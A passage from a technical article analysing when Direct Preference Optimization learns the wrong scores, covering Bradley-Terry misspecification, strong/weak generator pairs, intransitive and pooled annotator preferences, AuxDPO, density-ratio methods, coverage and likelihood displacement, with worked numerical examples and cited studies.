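$$w\,\Big[H(\omega) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\omega \,\|\, \hat\omega_\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat\omega_\theta = \sigma(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))$ is the model's predicted preference and $H(\omega)$ is the entropy of the observed one, $-\omega\log\omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$. Pairs in which the two responses are identical add only a constant. Training cannot change the entropy. For an 80 percent preference it is 0.50, which is the lowest loss that any model can reach on that pair. What training can reduce is the KL divergence between observed and predicted preferences. Pukdee and colleagues call the result a projection: among all sets of preferences that a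 Bradley-Terry model can express, the loss picks the set closest to the observed one, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it appears. If the observed preferences are themselves of Bradley-Terry form, the distance falls to zero and the loss recovers them, though only for pairs that occur in the data.

When no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' preferences, the fitted scores depend on how often each pair is compared. For example, annotators might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with odds of 2 to 1. No set of scores can represent this cycle. If all three pairs appear equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. If 80 percent of the comparisons are between A and B and the other two pairs have 10 percent each, the best fit prefers A to B with 64 percent, A to C with 57 percent and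 C to B with 57 percent, so the learned order is A, C, B. If 80 percent are between B and C instead, the learned order is B, A, C, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies DPO in this general setting. For preferences of any form, the optimum exists and is unique if the sampling distribution and the reference model give positive probability to every response, but it usually has no closed-form solution. The first-order condition for the optimum is that each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the opponents it meets in the data, equals its observed average win rate. Pan and colleagues describe how training reaches this point. If every response had its own adjustable score, a gradient step would raise the score of a response that wins more often on average than predicted and lower the score of one that wins less often.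 The scores stop changing once the averages agree, even if the predictions for individual pairs are still wrong. A network that cannot represent every set of scores adds further error.

### What pairs from a strong and a weak source teach

Two-source pairs are cheap to produce because they need no judge. A developer can have a larger model write the chosen responses and a smaller model of the same family write the rejected ones. Since each model answers the prompt separately, the independence assumption holds by construction. The density-ratio theorem then predicts that training will teach whatever distinguishes the two sources, in proportion to how well it distinguishes them. The sources differ in answer quality, but also in length, formatting and recurring phrases, and the loss has no information about which of these differences the developer wanted the model to learn.

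In practice a network has to find these differences in features that recur across prompts, since a dataset usually contains a single pair for each prompt and long responses almost never repeat. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single feature gives away. If a share $p_c$ of the chosen source's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected source's responses have some feature, a classifier that looks at nothing else identifies the chosen response with accuracy

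$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 70 percent of its answers and the weak model in 40 percent. Bullet points alone then identify the chosen response 65 percent of the time. More data doesn't help, because the difference is a property of the two models. The average difference can also be small even when the differences on particular kinds of prompts are large. If the strong model uses a certain format more often than the weak model for mathematics and less often for conversation, the two gaps may cancel across the dataset, but a network that recognizes the kind of prompt can exploit both.

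If bullet points are the only difference, the density ratio is 0.7/0.4 for answers with them and 0.3/0.6 for answers without, so training at a beta of 1 multiplies the odds of bullet points by 3.5. A reference model that uses them half the time would then use them 78 percent of the time, more than the strong model's 70 percent. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of bullet points would be about 276,000 to 1.

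Suppose also that the strong model is right 60 percent of the time and the weak one 50 percent, independently of format. Correctness multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a wrong answer with bullet points has a higher density ratio (1.4) than a right answer without them (0.6). The policy would still become more accurate than its reference, but it would learn the formatting much more strongly.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested a case in which the difference between chosen and rejected responses was known exactly. Each chosen response had three bold section headings and each rejected response had two. The model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, averaged 5.9 headings per answer before this training. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses reduced the average to 4.4, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading.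 Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1. The density ratio predicts the direction of both DPO changes and the lack of change for equal counts. The theorem does not cover the size of the jump to 81.1, because neither the chosen nor the rejected responses ever had 81 headings and the ratio is undefined for such answers. The network had learned that more headings are better and applied that rule far outside the range of the data.

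The same mechanism can also improve a model. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2, so the direction of the difference mattered, though the effects are small. At full scale, they replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had used GPT-4o as the judge. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the chosen responses, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on average over 11 benchmarks, although the model that wrote the chosen responses was no stronger than the model being trained.

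Curci and colleagues got much worse results from the same recipe. They started with a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, kept its prompts, and had pairs of models write new responses. OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, gained an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data. With the new data it lost 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs of generators. Six models from other families also improved when trained on the original data. When Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters wrote the pairs instead, three of the six got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

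The pattern in training fits the density-ratio account. With a fixed pair of generators, models learned to distinguish chosen from rejected responses more accurately and by wider margins during training than with the original data, but they did worse on the benchmarks. NCE has the same weakness when the noise is too easy to recognize. The original dataset had both more generators and a judge, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But Curci and colleagues also tried more generators without a judge, still labeling the larger model's response as chosen, and this recovered part of the lost benchmark performance for most of the models they tested.

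A larger pool of generators helps because each generator's habits then appear in both chosen and rejected responses. If the judge looks only at quality, and quality is unrelated to style across the pool, stylistic features no longer predict the label. But if stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label, however many models contribute.

We cannot tell from the theorem alone whether a given pair of generators will behave as in Geng and colleagues' experiments or as in those of Curci and colleagues. That depends on how large the difference in quality is relative to the other differences between the two models, and on which differences the network learns most easily. Even in mathematics, where correctness seems to be the obvious difference, it accounts for only part of what models learn. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter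 Nemotron model wrote all the responses and an 8-billion-parameter one trained on them with DPO, using every combination of correct and incorrect answers as chosen and rejected. The best and worst combinations ended up only 1.1 points apart, and pairs of two incorrect answers still improved the model. If chosen and rejected responses had differed only in correctness, two incorrect answers would have had a density ratio of 1, and the theory would predict no change. Either the responses also differed in some other way, or the training helped for a reason that the density ratio does not capture.

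## When do the learned scores fail to match the preferences behind the data?

Given unlimited judged pairs, DPO recovers the annotators' reward differences if the policy can express them and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If either condition fails, more comparisons of the same kind make the estimate converge on a wrong answer. Even when both hold, the learned scores describe changes from the reference model, so a policy with correct scores may still give a rejected response more probability than the chosen one.

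### A policy that cannot express the rewards

The derivation of DPO assumes a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so a change that raises one response's probability also changes others. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyze the case where annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly but no setting of the weights yields their rewards. DPO then learns the rewards, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, counting each pair of responses in proportion to its number of comparisons.

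Their example needs only three responses. Call them Best, Good and Worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $t$:

$$\pi(\text{Good}) \propto e^{t}, \qquad \pi(\text{Best}) \propto e^{-t}, \qquad \pi(\text{Worst}) \propto 1.$$

The reference model has $t = 0$ and gives each response a probability of 1/3. Raising $t$ makes Good more likely and Best less likely. With a beta of 1, which fits the published figures, the implicit rewards of Good, Best and Worst are $t$, $-t$ and 0, up to a shared constant. Good's reward should exceed Worst's by 1, which requires $t = 1$, but Best's should exceed Worst's by 2, which requires $t = -2$, so no value of $t$ meets both conditions.

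Suppose annotators compare Good with Worst 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times, and that their choices split in exactly the proportions that the rewards imply. The derivative of the loss with respect to $t$ is then

$$10\,[\sigma(2t) - 0.27] + 5\,[0.88 - \sigma(-t)] + 50\,[\sigma(t) - 0.73],$$

where 0.27, 0.88 and 0.73 are the true preferences for Good over Best, Best over Worst and Good over Worst. At $t = 0$ the three terms are about 2.3, 1.9 and −11.6. The last one outweighs the others, so training raises $t$, and it stops at 0.40.

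| Training | t | Best | Good | Worst | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons per pair | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

With the uneven counts, Best becomes the least likely response and the average reward falls below its starting value. With ten comparisons per pair, the same loss and annotators make Best the most likely response. If the other two pairs keep their 5 comparisons each, Good becomes more likely than Best once Good and Worst are compared 19 times. A smaller beta makes the result worse, because the policy has to move further to produce the same implicit rewards. At a beta of 0.1, $t$ would reach 4, and Best would have a probability of 0.03 percent.

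The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so missing coverage does not explain this failure. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model could not lower the reward like this, even with the same one-parameter policy. It can choose the reference model with zero KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher than the reference model on the penalized objective must also have a higher average reward. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues more generally that DPO's equivalence to RLHF may become unclear when training includes constraints.

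A developer can look for this failure by training twice on the same comparisons, weighting the pairs differently each time. If the policy can express the rewards and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, both runs should converge to the same implicit reward gaps. If the gaps differ by more than sampling noise, at least one of those conditions doesn't hold. To check whether the policy is too restricted, the developer can take prompts with several responses and many comparisons, and fit an unconstrained score to each response. If these scores predict the comparisons well and the policy does not, the policy is too restricted.

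### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward inside the loss. Free offsets could fit the labels by themselves and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore admits only offsets that satisfy, for a single prompt,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0.$$

These are the parts of a reward that the policy cannot act on. To a first approximation, adding them to the true reward would not change which policy reinforcement learning would pick. In the example, the gradient is 1 for Good, −1 for Best and 0 for Worst, so Good and Best must have equal offsets. Offsets of 1.5 for both, together with $t = -0.5$, give Good, Best and Worst total scores of 1, 2 and 0. Those scores match every comparison exactly, so the counts no longer matter.

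The approximation is accurate when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference. At a beta of 1, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective lies near $t = -1$, with an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about halfway to the optimum. At the usual beta of 0.1 or less, the guarantee is of little use.

AuxDPO produced large gains on language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. In law and history, DPO lowered accuracy while AuxDPO raised it. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6 percent after DPO and 52.0 percent after AuxDPO.

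I would be a stretch, though, to credit all of this to the repair of misspecification.

AuxDPO's constraint on the offsets has one equation for every trainable weight, and the model had 8 billion weights while the data had fewer than a million responses. The gradients of different responses are therefore likely to be linearly independent, and if they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint. The implementation enforces the constraint only softly, on each batch, and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, so the method tested on language models differs from the one in the theorem. AuxDPO also used about 82 gigabytes of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 for DPO. Its advantage was clear when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, and these results fit the theory best.

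### Preferences that fit no score

A larger network cannot help when the preferences themselves have no scores behind them. Let $f(y_1, y_2)$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If these log-odds are differences of scores, they cancel around any triangle of responses:

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0.$$

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* calls the left-hand side the curl and also proves the converse, that if the curl is zero for every triangle, scores exist that reproduce all the preferences. The triangle-curl, which is the average squared curl over random triples of responses, measures how far the preferences are from Bradley-Terry form.

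In the earlier cycle, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with odds of 2 to 1, so the curl is 3 log 2, or 2.08. But preferences can violate the condition without a cycle. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, all with odds of 2 to 1, the ranking is consistent, but the curl is still log 2, because scores that match the first two pairs imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict 61 percent for the two neighboring pairs and 72 percent for A over C, while the true figure is 67 percent for all three.

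The triangle-curl also limits how low the loss can go. For the best score function in a given class, the excess over the lowest loss that any predictor could reach is at most

$$\tfrac18\,(\text{approximation error of the class}) + \tfrac1{24}\,(\text{triangle-curl}).$$

Here the approximation error is the mean squared distance between the class and the closest set of score differences. More capacity can shrink this error towards zero, but it doesn't change the triangle-curl, which is a property of the annotators. If the preference probabilities and the model's predictions are both bounded away from 0 and 1, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl. For the cycle, with responses drawn uniformly, the triangle-curl is 0.96 and the upper bound is 0.040. The best scores are all equal, and their excess loss is 0.038.

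The calibration of the logistic loss, a standard result in statistics, implies that the share of comparisons the model predicts correctly is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$ below the best possible share. An excess loss of 0.01 could therefore lower this share by up to 14 percentage points. In the cycle, the bound is 27 points, and equal scores lower it by 11 points.

Checking a dataset for curl requires prompts with at least three responses, and many votes on all three pairs. With 20 votes per pair and preferences near 2 to 1, the standard error of the curl is about 0.8, which is small enough to detect the cycle but not the milder violation, which would take about 200 votes per pair. Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* leaves a practical estimator to future work.

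### Annotators with different values

Pooling annotators can produce preferences that no set of scores can represent, even when scores can represent each annotator's preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, with a reward gap of 2 between neighbors in each ranking. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model. The pooled annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 59 percent of the time. The best-fitting scores are equal even though no annotator is indifferent, so DPO would leave the policy unchanged.

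The values of the person who gave a label are hidden context because they affect the label but aren't recorded in the dataset. The loss combines the groups through average win rates, which the fitted scores have to match. If all pairs appear equally often, the scores therefore rank the responses by average win rate. This is the same order as a Borda count, in which each voter's ballot gives a response one point for every alternative ranked below it.

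A response that a majority prefers to every alternative can still lose a Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A gets 60 percent of the votes against B and 60 percent against C. B loses to A but gets every vote against C, so its average win rate is 70 percent, and DPO gives it the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 42 percent of annotators prefer A to B, although 60 percent do. If C were not in the dataset, A would have the highest score.

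B may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer never chose this voting rule, and its result depends on which other responses happened to be in the data. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* summarizes two recent papers on these problems. Jing Dong and colleagues (2026) split the excess risk into a representation error and an aggregation error caused by cycles in pooled preferences. Paul Gölz and colleagues (2026) quantify the loss from merging different Bradley-Terry annotators into a single policy or ranking.

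Mixed labels on a pair can mean that annotators have different values or that individual annotators are undecided. Asking the same people repeatedly can distinguish these cases. If each person gives the same answer every time but they still disagree with one another, the mixed labels come from differences between people rather than indecision. If the dataset identifies the annotators, a developer can also fit separate scores to each group and check whether they predict new labels better than the pooled scores do.

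### Density ratios as a remedy

Some methods avoid the Bradley-Terry model altogether. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, work with single responses that carry a label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up from a user. Their target is $\pi_+$, the distribution of good responses, and they assume that the reference model is a fixed mixture of good and bad ones:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\,\pi_+ + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_-.$$

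Given this assumption, a policy that equals $\pi_+$ determines the ratio of bad to good for every response, namely

$$g_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Training fits this ratio by logistic regression on good and bad responses. The loss is $\log(1+g_\theta)$ for good responses and $\log(1+1/g_\theta)$ for bad ones. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the learned policy converges to $\pi_+$ whatever form the preferences take.

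For judged pairs, one can work out what that target is. Suppose both responses come from the reference model, and split each pair into one good and one bad example. The mixture assumption then holds exactly with $\alpha = 1/2$, and

$$\pi_+(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,W(y),$$

where $W(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the reference model. The policy learns to imitate the winner of a contest between two samples. Average win rates thus return by another route: in the example with 60 and 40 percent, B again gains more than A, and in the cycle nothing changes. The method is consistent because it aims at a quantity that always exists, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between annotators. It is also more cautious than DPO at a small beta, since no response can more than double its probability.

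The mixture assumption is less plausible for other data. Public datasets often contain responses that the reference model did not generate. The assumption also requires the share $\alpha$ to be the same for every prompt, which is false for a model that answers most arithmetic questions well and most legal questions badly. Still, Higuchi and Suzuki split a paired dataset in this way and got results comparable to or slightly better than DPO's on five benchmarks, using models of up to 7 billion parameters.

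Higuchi and Suzuki's training was unstable at first, with sudden spikes in the gradient. One possible cause is that, at $\alpha = 1/2$, the modelled ratio $g_\theta$ falls to zero when the policy gives a response twice its reference probability, which makes the loss on a bad response infinite. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, also point to the true ratio, which is infinite for any response that occurs only among the bad examples. Higuchi and Suzuki suppressed the spikes by passing each loss term through a function that flattens large values, but Takahashi and colleagues note that the consistency proof does not cover this altered loss.

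Takahashi and colleagues estimate $\pi_+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, which under the mixture assumption can never exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, their loss is

$$(1+\alpha)\log(1+\rho) - \log\rho \quad\text{on good responses}, \qquad (1-\alpha)\log(1+\rho) \quad\text{on bad ones}.$$

The push on a good response stops when $\rho$ reaches $1/\alpha$, and no single example can have a gradient weight above 1. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the loss matches, term for term, the MIO loss that Lv and colleagues derived from mutual information. The change also improves the error bound by removing a division by the square of the smallest probability that $\pi_+$ gives to any response it can produce. That division made the original bound useless for long texts. The method still needs a constant $\alpha$.

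### Correct scores, unlikely responses

Suppose now that the policy is flexible, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited. If a share $\eta$ of annotators prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

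*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to calculate how often an ideally trained model would give the chosen response the higher probability. An 80 percent preference at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen response by $4^{10}$, about a million. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of one half each lower a response's probability by the same factor. If the chosen response is longer than the rejected one by more than twenty such tokens, it can remain the less likely of the two even after ideal training.

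Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the open models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets. On one dataset with several votes per pair, Zephyr scored 42 percent, while the formula for a perfectly trained model gave 90 to 100 percent, depending on beta. Dividing log-probabilities by response length raised Zephyr's score only to 54 percent. The formula's figures are somewhat too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote among a few raters as near certainty.

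The mismatch arises partly because the loss on a misranked pair may have to fall a long way before the ranking changes. If the reference model gives the rejected response $e^c$ times the probability of the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. With a beta of 0.1, it must fall to about 0.22 when $c$ is 14 and to 0.007 when $c$ is 50. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preference data, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

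A model with low ranking accuracy can still give good answers. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.0000009 to each of a million good long answers to a prompt, and 0.1 to one bad short answer. It then answers well nine times out of ten, but ranks the bad answer above every good one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that rate fell.

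In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. They argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. When a pair fails this condition, they say, RLHF leaves it in the wrong order because correcting it would increase the KL penalty by more than it would improve the reward, while DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses.

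The "only if" part of Yang and colleagues' proof treats each pair as if annotators always chose the same response. Under that assumption a wider gap always lowers the loss, so DPO has no finite optimum, even for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. When the data contains both outcomes in their true proportions, the policy in the formula above minimizes the loss whichever response the reference model favors, and that policy is also the RLHF optimum. The difference they describe between DPO and RLHF therefore comes from having one label per pair. Their observation that both methods can share an optimum that ranks a pair the wrong way round still holds.

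One study found that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would rank 45.5 percent of the pairs in the study's dataset wrongly. The log-ratio between chosen and rejected responses under the reference model had a standard deviation of 47, while the rewards shifted it by only 0.20 on average. But at this beta, a shift of 0.20 implies an average reward gap of 0.02, or a 50.5 percent preference for the chosen response, which seems too weak for pairs that a developer would select for training. If every pair had an 80 percent preference instead, the shift would be 13.9, and about a third of the pairs would still be ranked wrongly, assuming roughly normal log-ratios.

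Yang and colleagues tested how much the reference model matters by deliberately making it worse. They fine-tuned it on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent. Their own method, constrained preference optimization, subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap inside the loss, so that training pushes harder on each pair. It reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent. With the ordinary reference model, under an earlier judge, the two methods had been only 1.5 points apart. This supports the view that DPO depends heavily on its starting point, but the worsened model was both the reference and the initial policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two roles.

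This failure is the easiest of the three to find before training. The reference model's probabilities for both responses show how large a correction each pair needs. Repeated votes or a calibrated reward model show how large a correction the preference can supply at a given beta. Comparing the responses' lengths helps to tell whether the reference model favors worse answers or merely shorter ones.

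## What happens to responses that appear in no comparison?

DPO takes little compute because the normalizing constant cancels between the chosen and the rejected response. The loss therefore depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, not on their total probability or on how the policy divides the rest among responses that nobody compared.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response to some prompt a probability of 0.20, the rejected response 0.10, and all other responses together 0.70. Let beta be 1. Consider one policy with probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.979, and another with 0.29, 0.0145 and 0.6955. Both make the chosen response 20 times as likely as the rejected one, compared with twice as likely under the reference model, so both have an implicit reward gap of log 10 and a loss of log 1.1, or about 0.095. The losses are equal even though the first policy produces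 the chosen response only a tenth as often as the reference model does.

More labels on the same pair would not help. If annotators prefer the chosen response 10 times out of 11, a gap of log 10 is exactly right, and every policy with odds of 20 to 1 minimizes the loss. The KL-penalized objective of RLHF has only one optimum, but finding it requires the rewards of the other responses. If those responses all have the same reward, the optimum could be any of these:

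| Chosen | Rejected | All others | Optimal if the others' reward is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 2.6 above the chosen response's |
| 0.22 | 0.011 | 0.769 | equal to the chosen response's |
| 0.29 | 0.0145 | 0.6955 | 0.4 below the chosen response's |
| 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.25 | equal to the rejected response's |

Nobody rated the other responses, so we can't tell from the data which row is right. Labels determine the difference in reward between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt, so nearly every possible response is connected to no other.

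### Coverage

NCE avoids this problem by requiring noise that covers every possible outcome, so with unlimited data every response eventually appears among the negatives. Pairs sampled from a language model formally meet this requirement. But the guarantee holds only if there are many responses to each prompt, or if the network generalizes correctly from the few it has.

Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. They conclude that DPO has no mechanism for promoting a good response that is missing from the dataset. In their proof, they adjust each response's log-ratio separately, without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, and drop terms of second order in the learning rate.

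Suppose each response in the example has its own score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. When the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, their probabilities are 0.46 and 0.023, and the other responses together have 0.51. The other responses lose probability only through rescaling, so their proportions to one another stay the same. In this model, training on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely.

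A neural network uses the same weights to score every response, so a training step on one pair also changes the scores of responses that appear in no pair. The theorem therefore describes what the loss itself can determine, while the scores of those other responses depend on how the network generalizes.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which accurate implicit rewards on the reference model's responses guarantee a good policy. The condition, called global coverage, is that no policy can give any response more than $C$ times its probability under the reference model. If it holds, DPO falls short of the optimal KL-penalized objective by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit rewards on responses sampled from the reference model. Without global coverage, DPO has no performance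 guarantee.

Their counterexample has three responses. The reference model gives two of them a probability of 1/2 each and never produces the third. If both of those two have a reward of 0, the reference model is already optimal. Suppose a policy's implicit rewards for these two are both too low by 0.01. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but at a beta of 1 their probabilities add up to 0.99, and the remaining 1 percent must go to the third response. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. At a beta of 0.1, the same error would move almost 10 percent of the probability to the third response.

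Reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the third response would incur a penalty as soon as the policy produced it. Song and colleagues show that if the learned rewards stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. Coverage is then needed only for policies within that divergence, which is a weaker requirement, though its constant can still be very large. The reward model is not trained on labels for uncompared responses either, so its scores for them are also guesses, but the bound on rewards limits the effect of an error.

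Real language models give every response some probability, so $C$ is finite, but it is too large to be a useful bound in practice. For the 40-token continuations in Deng and colleagues' experiment, $C$ would be at least $10^{188}$, the number of possible continuations. If DPO works in practice, it must be because networks generalize well from the responses they are trained on.

### Likelihood displacement

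Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss.

Earlier explanations involved limited model capacity, interactions between training examples or between tokens, and the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment simple enough to rule out most of these. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was one token. They first trained each model on the preferred answers with supervised fine-tuning, then used DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of answers. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with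 different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
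| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

Many of the gains went to the same word with a leading space or different capitalization, which is harmless. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" also made it more likely to answer "Yes". Results were similar for models without the initial fine-tuning and for models trained with IPO, another pairwise loss.

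The explanation lies in the last layer of the network. A language model computes the score of each possible next token as the inner product of two vectors. One is the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and the other is the token's unembedding. Write $W_w$ and $W_l$ for the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. A training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, so the score of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

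$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle.$$

An invented example with two-dimensional unembeddings shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how casual it is, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). A step of size 1 in this direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 3. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, so the loss falls as intended. But "Yes" gains the most because "No" and "Never" are both negative words, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, leaving a direction along which "Yes" scores higher than both.

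Razin and colleagues' theorem for one-token responses agrees with this account. The chosen token loses more probability when its unembedding is more similar to the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. The proof treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, and the unembeddings also change during training, which the example leaves out.

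For longer responses, hidden embeddings matter too. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of the pair is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score means that the rejected response resembles the chosen one, and it predicts more displacement. The theorem gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient. The CHES score sets every coefficient to 1 because they were mostly positive in the models that Razin and colleagues examined.

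To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained separate models on each group. In every model tested, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the groups with the lowest scores, chosen responses gained probability. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

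However, the score partly measures response length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with $m$ chosen tokens and $n$ rejected tokens would score $m(n-m)$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real hidden embeddings are similar enough for length to affect the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 percent of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, and pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses. No baseline used length alone, so the test does not show how much of the prediction comes from similar content rather than length.

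### Safety training that reduced refusals

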